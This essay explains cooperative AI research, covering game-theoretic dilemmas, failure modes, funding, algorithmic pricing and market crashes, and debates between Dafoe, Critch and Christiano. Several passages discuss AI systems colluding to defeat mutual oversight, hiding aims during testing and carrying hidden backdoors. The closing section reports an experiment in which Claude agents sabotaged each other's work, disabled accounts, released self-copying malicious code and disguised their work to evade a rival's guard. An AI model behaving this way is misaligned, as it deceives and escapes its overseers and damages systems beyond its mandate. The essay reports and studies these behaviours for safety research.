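# Cooperative AI as a complement to AI safety

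## What cooperative AI research tries to achieve

Cooperative AI is a field of research on how people and AI systems can find and keep arrangements that leave all of them better off. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) named the field and defined it as AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare, meaning how well off they are taken together. The AI systems are mostly agents, which take actions towards a goal, usually with tools and little supervision. Each agent acts for a person or organisation, called its principal. An agent that bids in an auction or drives a car will meet other people, and their agents, whose goals differ from its principal's.

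A year later, Dafoe, Bachrach and colleagues (2021) made the case for the field in *Nature*, in *Cooperative AI*. They wrote that AI assistants and recommendation algorithms already dealt with billions of people every day but still had little understanding of humans, and that self-driving cars were getting good at handling the physical world but were still poor at coordinating with other cars and pedestrians. According to the Cheriton School of Computer Science's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), they also thought cooperative intelligence was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research. Much of the case for a separate field rests on that prediction, because there would be little reason to fund the work separately if general progress in AI also produced the ability to cooperate.

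### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game in game theory, is a simple example of the basic difficulty. Suppose agents A and B work for different firms, and each holds data that the other could use. Each agent can cooperate by sharing its data or defect by withholding it. The table gives the payoffs, with A's listed first.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
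| A withholds | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B shares, A gets 3 by sharing and 5 by withholding. If B withholds, A gets 0 by sharing and 1 by withholding. Withholding is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B because the table is symmetrical. Both withhold and get 1 each, for a total of 2. If both had shared, the total would have been 6, so they lose two thirds of the attainable welfare. This happens even though both agents can see the whole table and neither makes a mistake.

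Economists call this kind of situation a social dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating, but all do worse if none cooperates. Moving from 1, 1 to 3, 3 would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. The research is largely a search for ways to make such improvements possible.

Social dilemmas are a kind of mixed-motive situation, in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Mixed-motive situations are far more common than pure contests. Dafoe and colleagues cite a catalogue of the 144 distinct games that two players with two options each can play, once payoffs are reduced to rankings. The overwhelming majority of these games contain some common interest. AI research had nonetheless concentrated on contests such as chess, Go and two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss and neither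 can benefit from cooperating. Dafoe and colleagues sorted citations by keyword, which they acknowledge is a rough proxy, and found a wide gap between fields. Work on pure conflict received around 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent research.

### Four capabilities

Dafoe and colleagues sort the abilities that help parties escape such traps into four groups: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They illustrate all four with self-driving cars.

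Understanding means being able to predict what others will do, often by grasping their beliefs and wishes. A self-driving car needs to judge whether a pedestrian walking fast while looking at a phone has noticed it, or whether a driver is urgently trying to cross several lanes. Poor understanding can prevent mutual gains even when nobody has a reason to cheat. Dafoe and colleagues describe two researchers who want to work together and must choose between two problems, but only one of them has a strong preference. If the other doesn't know that preference, they may choose the wrong problem and leave both worse off.

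Communication lets parties share what they know and intend. A car should understand a police officer who waves it through a junction, and it should be able to warn the cars behind it of debris on the road. In the stag hunt, another standard game, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. In the version that Dafoe and colleagues give, a shared stag is worth 1 to each hunter, a hare is worth 0, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets −1.2. The stag is worth trying for only if a hunter thinks the other will come with a probability above 1.2/2.2, or about 55%. If one hunter says "stag", that is enough for them to coordinate, because the speaker gains nothing by lying. Talk no longer works this way when interests conflict. If two drivers head straight for each other and each wants the other to swerve, a driver may pretend not to have heard what the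 other said.

A commitment is a promise that is credible because the promiser can't break it, would lose by breaking it, or would be seen breaking it. For example, car A wants to cross several lanes of busy traffic, and car B would open a gap if A could commit to moving on rather than staying in B's lane. Commitment also solves the prisoner's dilemma. When A commits to share if and only if B shares, B gets 3 by sharing and 1 by withholding, so B shares out of self-interest.

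Institutions are the conventions, norms and formal rules within which parties deal with each other. For cars, they might include congestion charges, or a navigation app that finds routes better for drivers as a whole and gives each driver a reason to keep using it. Repeated dealing is one of the simplest examples. Suppose A and B meet repeatedly, and each shares until the other withholds once, then withholds in every later round. Let δ be the value an agent places on the next round relative to the present one. Sharing throughout is worth 3/(1 − δ). Withholding now brings 5, followed by 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ) in total. Sharing is at least as good when δ is 1/2 or more, so two agents that expect to meet again, and care enough about it, can sustain cooperation that would fail in a single meeting.

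Rohin Shah, in the *Alignment Newsletter*, summarises the *Nature* commentary as covering three settings. AI systems may cooperate with each other, as in the card game Hanabi or the board game Diplomacy. An AI system may cooperate with people, which requires it to understand them and, when there are several, their norms and institutions. People may also use AI to cooperate with each other, as when machine translation lets them work together without a common language. Shah, who worked at DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, had most hope for AI that helps others cooperate, because he saw the most room for improvement there. He was less sure which method to use. The commentary favoured training many agents together by trial and error, but he thought refining a large language model with human judgements of cooperative behaviour might work better.

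### Skill and disposition

An agent can have cooperative skill, the ability to find, agree on and carry out arrangements that raise joint welfare, without having a cooperative disposition, the inclination to be helpful or generous. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds the field, defines cooperative intelligence in terms of skills and says the definition needs more work. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) treats dispositions separately, with examples such as an aversion to unequal outcomes and a greater concern for future rewards.

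The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the difference. Suppose A is generous and values each unit of B's payoff at w units of its own. If B shares, A rates sharing at 3 + 3w and withholding at 5, so it shares once w reaches 2/3. If B withholds, A rates sharing at 5w and withholding at 1 + w, so it shares once w reaches 1/4. With w at 2/3 or above, A therefore shares whatever B does. Two such agents get 3 each, but a selfish B that meets a generous A gets 5 and leaves A's principal with nothing. An agent with no generosity can still reach 3, 3 if it can make the conditional promise described above.

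The field also has a practical reason to emphasize skill. Hammond and colleagues point out that remedies that depend on changing agents' objectives are unlikely to help when self-interested companies develop those agents independently. They think training could still shape dispositions to some extent, for example by making agents less vengeful or less prone to treat every interaction as a contest. A good measure of cooperation would probably have to capture both disposition and skill. The Cooperative AI Foundation has given $347,424 to a University of Michigan project that scores agents by outcomes, so that both concern for others' welfare and competence in promoting it count.

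### Vertical and horizontal relations

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its principal intends. Dafoe and colleagues describe alignment as a "vertical" problem, in which there is one clear principal whose wishes take priority over the agent's. They describe the core of cooperative AI as "horizontal" because it concerns several principals whose preferences all count. Researchers in the field largely take the parties' preferences as given and look for what they can achieve together. If two companies each have a perfectly obedient agent to negotiate a contract, both agents are aligned, but the companies still want different prices. On this view, safety and cooperation are complements because alignment alone does not remove conflicts between the people the agents serve.

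Dafoe and colleagues think alignment research gives too little attention to bargaining, trust, commitment and credible communication. These matter less when the parties want the same thing, as a human and a fully aligned agent do, which makes that pair an edge case for a theory of cooperation.

In practice, research on cooperation and alignment overlaps. Shah notes that an agent that is good at understanding people should be easier to align with its own principal. A principal may also be a group, such as a company or a city council, whose members disagree. To do what the group intends, an agent must first address a cooperation problem among its members as part of the alignment problem.

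### Three ways to fail

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by what the agents want and by whether anyone should want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when parties with compatible goals fail to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues built a small example with two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model. They trained one copy on American driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian conventions that required pulling to the left. Both copies aimed to clear a path, but they failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for the unmodified models. The experiment shows that two agents can block an emergency vehicle even when each is competent by its own rules. It doesn't measure how often such clashes will occur, because the experimenters put the clash into the training data.

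Conflict is a failure to cooperate that arises because the parties' goals partly clash. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome in a mixed-motive situation that leaves a Pareto improvement unused. This includes wars and lawsuits, but also much smaller problems. For example, an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. This suits the user, but if everybody's assistant did it, the booking system would stop working for all of them.

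Collusion is cooperation between agents that harms people outside the group or defeats oversight of the agents. Cooperative skill makes collusion easier, which is a problem for a field that aims to increase that skill.

Hammond and colleagues think it is reasonable to expect miscoordination to decrease as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about one another. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because more capable agents are also better at pursuing aims that hurt others. The 2021 prediction that cooperation will not emerge as a by-product of general AI progress is therefore much weaker for agents with a common goal than for agents whose interests diverge.

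Hammond and colleagues add seven risk factors, conditions that can bring about more than one kind of failure:

- information asymmetries: one party knows something that another does not, which invites deception and breaks up bargains;
- network effects: a small change in some agents, or in the links between them, alters the behaviour of the whole group;
- selection pressures: training, or competition for users, rewards undesirable behaviour;
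- destabilising dynamics: agents adapt to each other and set off feedback loops that nobody can predict;
- commitment and trust: parties forgo gains because they cannot make credible promises;
- emergent agency: a group of harmless systems acquires abilities or goals that no member has alone;
- multi-agent security: the links between agents open new routes for attack.

### Wealth and well-being

In this literature, "joint welfare" often means something narrower than human happiness. In discussing shared resources, Hammond and colleagues use "welfare" for the extent to which a group of agents achieve their objectives, and they warn that they do not mean well-being. For gains in this kind of welfare to improve human well-being, the agents' objectives must match what their principals want, the gains must reach people who can benefit from them, and any money gained must buy something that improves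 lives.

How we judge an outcome can depend on how the payoffs are divided. In the prisoner's dilemma, the totals are 6 when both share, 5 when only one does, and 2 when neither does. Judged by the total, one-sided sharing is nearly as good as mutual sharing, even though one party gets nothing. The Pareto standard does not count a move from neither sharing (1, 1) to one-sided sharing (5, 0) as an improvement, because someone loses. Dafoe and colleagues also mention a looser standard, Kaldor–Hicks efficiency, which requires only that the winner could compensate the loser, not that they actually do. The move meets this standard because the winner could hand over 2, leaving the parties with 3 and 2.

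Another method, Nash welfare, multiplies the payoffs. Mutual sharing then scores 9, mutual withholding 1 and one-sided sharing 0, so the outcome that leaves one party with nothing falls to last place. This method is attractive because it doesn't require comparing how strongly different people want things. If all of one party's payoffs are doubled, every product doubles and the ranking stays the same. The Cooperative AI Foundation has funded research by Ariel Procaccia at Harvard into Nash welfare and other methods for AI systems that must serve a whole group.

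An arrangement can raise total income while lowering total well-being, because an extra dollar usually means more to a poor person than to a rich one. Economists often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of income. Under that assumption, consider an arrangement that takes $100 a month from someone who earns $1,000 and gives $300 a month to someone who earns $10,000. Total income rises by $200, but total well-being falls because the poorer person loses about three and a half times as much well-being as the richer person gains. A tally of gains and losses may also leave out time, safety and privacy, as well as the losses of people who had no part in the deal.

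Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large, widely spread gains in cooperative skill tend to be good for welfare on balance. By definition, cooperation benefits those who take part, and they expect this benefit often to outweigh the harm to those left out. They also argue that gains in the power to coerce tend to cancel out when everybody has them, much as two chess players who train equally hard stay level, whereas gains in cooperative skill add up. Finally, they appeal to biological and human history, in which larger cooperative structures have tended to do better than smaller parasitic ones. The hypothesis depends heavily on the gains being widely spread. If the best agents go first to those who can pay for them, gains in coercive power may not cancel out. The historical argument is also weaker for well-being than for wealth, since a large state can outlast its smaller neighbours without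 giving its subjects better lives.

### Who does the work and who pays for it

The Cooperative AI Foundation started with a $15 million commitment from the philanthropic funder Macroscopic Ventures. Its trustees include Dafoe, Hadfield, Horvitz and Graepel, four of the six people who wrote the *Nature* commentary. The foundation also published the report by Hammond and colleagues. A fairly small group has thus defined the field and directed a good part of its money. The foundation says it favours differential progress, which means advancing beneficial capabilities faster than related harmful ones.

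The Cooperative AI Foundation's early grants went mostly to universities. They include $500,000 for a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon on the decision theory and game theory of cooperation between machines, and $450,000 for research on how large language models negotiate and deceive. A 2023 contest tested whether agents could cooperate with partners they had not met, and drew 672 submissions from 117 teams. *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) reports 240 applications for the foundation's PhD fellowship, 35% more than the year before, and 14 new fellows.

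The largest recent step is a joint fund of up to $10 million, which the Cooperative AI Foundation opened in June 2026 with Google DeepMind, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and the British research agency ARIA. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, supports it. *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) offers researchers up to $300,000 or up to $1 million, depending on the tier. The money is for building realistic test environments, studying and monitoring large agent populations, and stress-testing the systems agents use to establish identity, reputation and commitments. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) describes the company's previous decade of work as centred on individual models. Applications closed on 9 August, and the partners expect to name the recipients in autumn 2026. The Cooperative AI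 Foundation announced its first chief executive on 8 September.

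## Why safe systems can still fail together

### A textbook for $23.7 million

In April 2011, two Amazon sellers, profnath and bordeebook, each offered a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, a developmental biology textbook, and used a simple program to price it. Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, which kept profnath slightly cheaper. A few hours later, bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. The evolutionary biologist Michael Eisen worked out these multipliers and wrote about them on his blog (The Register, 2011). According to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, Eisen presumed that bordeebook charged more because it had no copy and would have to buy one elsewhere if a customer ordered it.

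One full round multiplied bordeebook's price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684. The price therefore rose by almost 27% a day and doubled roughly every three days. Heer (2011), in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, quotes Eisen on the prices his laboratory first saw: used copies started at $35.54, and the cheaper of the two new ones cost $1,730,045.91. Applying the two rules from that point gives these prices:

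| Round | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $1,730,046 | $2,198,177 |
| 1 | $2,194,440 | $2,788,232 |
| 2 | $2,783,492 | $3,536,674 |
| 3 | $3,530,662 | $4,486,020 |
| 5 | $5,680,525 | $7,217,612 |
| 7 | $9,139,465 | $11,612,503 |
| 10 | $18,651,736 | $23,698,690 |

The calculated price after ten rounds is within $35 of the actual peak of $23,698,655.93. The book reached that peak on 18 April, when profnath noticed and intervened, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011).

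Neither program malfunctioned. Against a competitor with a fixed price of $40, profnath's program would have charged $39.93 and bordeebook's $50.82, so a test of either one against ordinary sellers would have found nothing wrong. The problem arose because each program set its price as a fixed multiple of the other's. When two sellers do this, prices grow without limit if the product of the multipliers is above 1 and fall towards zero if it is below 1.

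The episode did little harm, since readers could still buy a cheap used copy and the sellers at most lost a sale. It is also imperfect evidence about aligned systems, because both sellers presumably wanted to sell a book, and a program aligned with that goal would not have set a price in the millions. A maximum price in either program would have stopped the spiral. Still, the case shows that a program can follow its owner's instructions exactly and look fine when tested alone, yet fail when it interacts with another program.

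### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Trading programs caused a much more serious failure in American financial markets the year before. The staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), spent almost five months investigating it. They released preliminary findings on 18 May and final findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

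Investors were already nervous that day because of the crisis in Greece, and sellers were struggling to find buyers. At 2:32 p.m., a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. CFTC commissioner Chilton valued them at over $4 billion in his statement *Crash Cart* (2010). According to the final report, as quoted in Mother Jones' *What Caused the Flash Crash* (2010), the program set its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

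This kind of rule is sensible as long as heavy trading means there are many buyers. Selling 75,000 contracts at 9% of volume requires a total volume of about 833,000 contracts. In a quiet market, the sale would be slow enough for other traders to absorb. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the sale took 20 minutes, which implies that the market as a whole traded an average of roughly 42,000 contracts a minute. Much of that trading reflected distress. Once the sales had exhausted the available buyers, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, began to sell aggressively too. Their sales pushed prices down and added to the volume, and the higher volume made the investor's program sell faster.

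The fall then spread from futures to shares through arbitrageurs, who trade on price gaps between markets. According to the final report's executive summary, which the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces, the main indices were already down more than 4% from the day before when they fell another 5–6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. Many of the almost 8,000 shares and exchange-traded funds on the market fell 5%, 10% or even 15%. The Dow Jones index lost nearly 1,000 points before closing 348 down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

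Press reports named the investor as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. The firm said it had not intended to disrupt the market and was one of possibly 250 investors trading the contract that day (CNNMoney, 2010). Chilton also thought there was no single culprit. As with the textbook, it is easy to fault a single program, because a seller that ignores the price takes an obvious risk. But this risk depended on how other programs would respond, which the firm could not have learned by studying its own program.

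The final report made no specific recommendations for preventing another crash, which surprised some people on Wall Street. The two regulators' joint advisory committee made recommendations later. Small flash crashes still happen often, but exchanges now halt trading when a price moves suddenly, and they have rules for cancelling trades made during the disruption. These rules matter because an index's recovery does not compensate people who sold near the bottom.

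### Dafoe's argument

In a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, described both of these cases as harm that nobody intended. His main argument also covers systems that do exactly what their principals want.

Suppose researchers solve alignment, but the great powers do not learn to coordinate. Each power then builds AI systems that serve its own interests against the others. Dafoe points out that conflict between great powers has been one of the main causes of human suffering. He thinks American and Soviet leaders risked nuclear war for political advantage, and that the expected harm was arguably greater than that of the world wars. Perfectly obedient AI would not have removed their reasons for taking those risks.

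Military AI might also leave leaders less time to back down. Rob Wiblin noted in an interview with Dafoe that an exchange of threats now takes days or weeks because leaders have to meet and think. Military AI systems could exchange threats in minutes. Dafoe mentioned Paul Scharre, who writes about AI in warfare and worries about a "flash escalation", similar to a flash crash in a stock market. A stock exchange can halt all trading in a crash because every trader has accepted its rules, but no authority can stop two armies this way.

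Dafoe then makes what he calls a strong claim, that the world may not need to solve alignment fully. He imagines that researchers have solved 90% of it. The systems behave as intended within certain bounds, but people know that they can't trust the systems beyond those bounds. If humanity could coordinate, it could use AI only where it was safe. Without coordination, a country or company that held back would have to worry that its rivals would not. Combining the two conditions gives four cases:

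| | The main powers coordinate | The main powers do not coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is aligned** | Systems do what their principals want, and the principals can settle their disputes | Obedient systems serve principals who are in conflict, and wars and arms races remain possible |
| **AI is only partly aligned** | People keep the systems within the limits where they are safe | Competition pushes people to use the systems beyond those limits |

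Dafoe thinks the world could still do badly in the top-right cell and well in the bottom-left cell, so he describes global coordination as almost necessary and sufficient for a good outcome.

The bottom-left cell depends on people knowing where the safe limits are, and coordination alone can't tell them. Agreeing to stay within a limit does little good if the limit is in the wrong place. *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) gives a calculation that shows how precise this knowledge may have to be. Suppose people and AI systems perform some operation a million times, and a single failure would be a catastrophe. To be just 55% sure that no failure occurs, they must be 99.99994% sure of each operation on average. If each operation were 99.999% safe, the chance of getting through all million without a failure would be about 1 in 22,000.

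Deception makes the problem worse. If a system can hide its real aims during testing, every government could sign and obey a treaty whose limits are based on misleading tests. Dafoe says the problem of deception may first appear around the critical period, when there is little time left to study it. So his strong claim requires safety research to have succeeded in measuring what AI systems will do, even if it has failed to control them fully.

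The claim also depends on what "global coordination" means. In Dafoe's description, a coordinated humanity acts with wisdom and prudence, or appoints a reasonable decision maker to weigh the risks for everyone. If coordination includes good judgement, its good results are unsurprising. If it means only that the main powers can make and keep agreements, it removes the pressure to race, but they might still all underestimate the danger and agree to develop AI quickly and share the profits.

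Alignment would also be sufficient if it were defined broadly enough. If "aligned AI" means AI that does what is good for humanity as a whole, aligned systems would not help great powers fight each other. Critch rejects this broad definition and uses "alignment" only for a system's relation to a particular person or institution. When both terms are defined narrowly, neither condition guarantees a good outcome, and each is more useful when the other holds. This supports Dafoe's more modest conclusion that people should work on both, but it doesn't show that either could replace the other.

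### Critch's ranking of research areas

Critch identified a similar problem about four years before Dafoe's interview, but recommended different work. He asked which existing fields of AI research would most help existential safety, which he defines as preventing AI from posing risks comparable to human extinction. About half of his motivation was a concern that alignment research usually deals with one person and one AI system, and that progress on that case would not be enough. He scored ten fields, calling the scores entirely subjective, and guessed how neglected each would be by 2030.

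| Field | What researchers in it work on | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Making AI systems and their makers answerable | 8/10 | 5/10 |
| Interpretability | Finding out how a system reaches its outputs | 8/10 | 2/10 |
| Computational social choice | Combining many people's preferences into one decision | 7/10 | 4/10 |
| Fairness | Treating the people a system affects fairly | 6/10 | 2/10 |
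| Human–robot interaction | How people and machines deal with each other | 6/10 | 3/10 |
| Side-effect minimization | Avoiding unintended damage | 4/10 | 4/10 |
| Agent foundations | The theory of agents and their decisions | 3/10 | 7/10 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training several agents together by trial and error | 2/10 | 0/10 |
| Preference learning | Teaching a system what people want | 1/10 | 0/10 |
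| Out-of-distribution robustness | Keeping systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions | 1/10 | 1/10 |

Preference learning and robustness are close to the centre of alignment research, but Critch ranks them last because companies already need them to sell products. He thinks release decisions depend so heavily on reliability that better methods mostly lead companies to release systems sooner. The fields he ranks highest help society govern AI. He argues that a company can more easily dismiss a public demand, such as one for fairness, when the necessary techniques are ten years away than when they are one year away, so researchers who develop them early make the demand harder to refuse.

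Critch gives multi-agent reinforcement learning only 2/10, although the founders of cooperative AI favoured it. He expects companies to use it mainly to run fleets of fast-interacting machines. He sees most promise in projects that get separately trained agents to cooperate on competitive tasks, which could reduce destructive conflicts between such fleets. But he warns that even this work could help machines cooperate in ways that exclude people, who might gradually lose their influence to machines that cooperate better and faster. His ranking therefore supports cooperative AI's premise that alignment is not enough, but casts doubt on one of its main methods.

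Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments on Critch's post. He thought alignment research could directly reduce the risk because if developers can control what their systems try to do, the systems are less likely to become very good at doing things no one wants. He added that aligned AI might help people negotiate and draft agreements, so progress on alignment could also improve coordination. Christiano agreed that improving institutions was one of the most important things to do, but he did not think computer scientists were the best people to do it.

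Critch answered that giving everyone a more powerful and loyal assistant strengthens each person without necessarily making society healthier, and may only speed up its problems. In his view, AI systems should fit into society from the start by being transparent and visibly fair and beneficial. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* develops this view through stories of human extinction that no single person or machine causes. One objection is that the machines in these stories are misaligned in the ordinary sense, because they do not serve the people and companies that own them, whereas a well-aligned assistant would warn its owner that the arrangement was heading for disaster. But the owner may be unable to change course alone, just as either party in a prisoner's dilemma can see the better outcome but not reach it.

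Christiano and Critch disagree mostly about quantities. Rohin Shah, who also took part in the discussion, has estimated a 10% risk of an existential catastrophe from failed alignment without special efforts to prevent it. He was more optimistic than Critch that society's usual ways of governing itself would cope with AI. Someone who shares Shah's estimates would put more effort into alignment, while Critch thought extinction was more likely to come from other problems than from individual systems having the wrong aims.

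### Whether capable AI will cooperate anyway

Dafoe calls the idea that very capable AI systems will be excellent at cooperating the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. If the hypothesis is true, Christiano's hope that alignment will lead to coordination looks well founded, because people would only need to align such systems, which would then solve the world's coordination problems themselves.

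Machines have some advantages over human negotiators, who would not have the patience to exchange as much information. Wiblin points out that a developer can copy a system and run it through a given situation many times to demonstrate how it will behave. Dafoe suggests that two parties could put their agents in a sealed box that outputs only a proposed deal or a report that there is none. The parties could then reveal what they really want without giving the other side an advantage. Dafoe thinks the most compelling scenario of this kind comes from Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI. In it, two rival AI systems would build a third from the ground up, each checking that the other had not secretly biased it, and then let the third system decide for both.

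Dafoe nonetheless has several reasons to doubt the hypothesis. Human negotiators share a biology and a fairly narrow range of goals, and they can learn about each other from facial expressions and newspapers. AI systems may have much stranger goals. Most people also value each additional gain less than the last, so they won't stake everything on an even bet. An AI system might value every gain equally and be willing to take such bets.

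Suppose two systems dispute resources worth 100, and a fight would destroy 20 and leave the winner with 80. If each has an even chance of winning and values all units equally, fighting is worth 40 to each, so both would do better with any division that gives each more than 40. But suppose each has private information that makes it believe its chance of winning is 70%. Fighting now seems worth 56 to each, and no division of 100 can give both that much. If they instead value an amount by its square root, as a cautious person might, the same fight seems worth only as much as a guaranteed 39 or so. A division of 100 can give both more than that, so they can settle despite their overconfidence.

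The systems could also settle if they showed each other their private information. In a negotiation, however, neither side has much reason to let the other inspect its internal workings, which might reveal the lowest offer it would accept. Inspection might also be unreliable. Developers can already give a model a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it behave quite differently, and others find these very hard to detect. Dafoe fears that a system could contain a backdoor that reversed the meaning of everything an inspector read, and Shulman's proposal depends on solving this problem.

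Research on AI conflict can make a difference only if capable systems sometimes fight even though fighting harms them. This could happen if advanced systems can start a damaging conflict before they can reliably avoid one, even if they eventually become very good at cooperating. Early in a race between several powerful systems, for instance, pausing to build tools for inspection and commitment could look too risky. Some systems might also want conflict for its own sake, perhaps out of spite. Better communication would not help with these systems, since they would not prefer any settlement to fighting.

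The research must also achieve something that alignment work would not. It could do so if aligned systems still get into conflicts that none of their principals would endorse on reflection. For example, developers might adopt a design that cannot make binding commitments and find it too late to change, or a disaster might leave people unable to correct a system that had misunderstood them. The research could also help if developers fail to align a system but can still make it less prone to conflict, for example by avoiding training environments that reward spite. It does not help when leaders knowingly order an unjustified war. In Dafoe's Cold War example, better negotiating agents could have done little about the brinkmanship unless the leaders preferred a settlement.

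### Whether markets will supply the skill

Wiblin objected, more practically, that agents that can't cooperate are bad at their jobs, so companies that sell agents would have every reason to make them cooperative, even without help from charities or academics. Dafoe accepts much of this and expects almost any programme of AI development to produce some cooperative skill. This is milder than the by-product prediction that he and his co-authors made in 2021. In the interview he argues only that early investment will make AI systems better at cooperating, at each level of general capability, than they would otherwise be.

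Dafoe thinks about alignment in the same way. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training. Researchers worried about AGI developed the method, and it later helped to make chatbots useful. Without them, he suggests, the market might have found it about two years later. A two-year head start matters if a skill would otherwise arrive just after the period when people need it most, but makes very little difference if there is plenty of time.

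Markets are also likely to supply some kinds of skill much sooner than others. Suppose a company can improve its negotiating agent in one of two ways. The first makes the agent better at finding good deals, which adds 10 to the total gain, shared equally between the customer and the other side. The second makes it better at bluffing. The customer gains 6, but the other side loses 8 because some good deals fall through. The customer will pay more for the second improvement because it brings them 6 instead of 5, even though it lowers joint welfare by 2. Dafoe similarly expects competition to make agents less generous than today's friendly chatbots seem, because people who send an agent to strike a deal want it to represent them faithfully.

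Other useful work has no obvious customer. A good test of cooperative skill would benefit every developer, including those that did not pay for it, and Dafoe thinks such tests are among the best things the Cooperative AI Foundation could fund. A mediator that both sides trust has a similar problem, because each side would rather own an agent that favours it. The market objection is more convincing for general methods of training many agents together. Critch expected companies to become so interested in these methods that they would not be neglected at all by 2030.

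### The risk of building social skill first

Another objection is that the abilities that make an aligned agent useful, such as understanding people, communicating persuasively and making credible threats, would make a misaligned one dangerous. *Cooperative AI: Three things that confused me as a beginner*, by a member of the Cooperative AI Foundation's staff, notes that most of the abilities cooperation requires are also needed for deception, manipulation and extortion. Several proposed safety measures rely on AI systems to supervise one another and would fail if the systems colluded. Dafoe considers this risk probably one of the biggest drawbacks of cooperative AI research for AGI safety.

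People could also lose out without any deception. If machines can make deals with each other much faster and more reliably than with people, they may stop dealing with people at all. Wiblin compared this with factory farming, in which human cooperation has produced wealth for people and enormous suffering for animals that can't bargain. Dafoe accepted this as an example of how better cooperation can harm those it excludes. He still thinks a general rise in cooperative skill is probably good on balance, partly because trade has benefited almost everyone in the long run, even though new trading partners may displace old ones. But the comparison with trade is reassuring only for people who have something others want, and many people might no longer have that if machines could do their work more cheaply.

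Whether additional cooperative skill is worth having depends largely on how likely the systems are to be aligned by the time their social skills become powerful. Let *a* be that probability, G the benefit of the additional skill if the systems are aligned, and H the harm if they are not. The skill is worth having if *a*G is greater than (1 − *a*)H, which means *a* must exceed H/(G + H). That threshold is 50% if the harm would be as large as the benefit, and 80% if it would be four times as large. Someone who thinks misaligned systems could permanently take control from humanity will regard H as far larger than G and will want alignment to come first. Dafoe's case for starting now depends on G being large, since he believes global coordination matters a great deal to whether things go well.

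The foundation's staff member replies that developers outside cooperative AI are already building these abilities, so the field should study them and try to encourage the beneficial uses. This answer is hard to reconcile with Dafoe's answer about markets. If the abilities will arrive in any case, research on them does little extra harm or good. The field can consistently give both answers only if they apply to different kinds of work. It can leave persuasion and bluffing to companies and concentrate on work that the market undersupplies and that would be less useful to a misaligned system. This includes tests for collusion, ways to check a mediator for hidden bias, and tools that help people reach agreements.

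## Agents sharing one software project

Dafoe doubted that very capable AI systems would cooperate well without special effort. Researchers can test this on a small scale with software projects, where several agents can edit the same files and run programs on the same computer. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several such experiments. They used only Anthropic's own Claude models, so groups that mix models from different developers may behave differently.

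### Three agents and one program

In the main experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model access to a server program written in Python. It told one copy to rewrite the program in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript, without telling any of them about the others. Each copy worked from its own virtual machine, a simulated computer, and each run lasted four hours. Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in real use.

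The three orders conflicted because all the agents were changing the same program. An agent that had installed its Rust version might return to find a TypeScript version in its place. Every model in the experiment quickly assumed that someone was obstructing it on purpose, rather than that another agent was following its own orders. The agents began to protect their own work and sabotage the others'. Each agent saw its rivals' measures as further attacks and a reason to retaliate.

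The sabotage became more aggressive as a run went on. Agents disabled each other's accounts, wrote programs that kept finding and stopping their rivals' work, and released malicious code that copied itself or posed as another agent's. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to disguise its Rust version as the TypeScript one so a rival's automatic guard would leave it alone. When a Mythos Preview agent considered locking the others out, it weighed the possible harm to "real colleagues" against an endless fight that would leave the server unusable.

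Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended. In some, one agent won by force, taking away the others' access. In others, all but one gave up. A run counted as a truce if all three agreed on a way to end the conflict, and as unsettled if they were still fighting when time ran out. Truces usually began when the agents realised that the others were also following orders. Many then removed their malicious code, left written apologies and asked for a person to step in.

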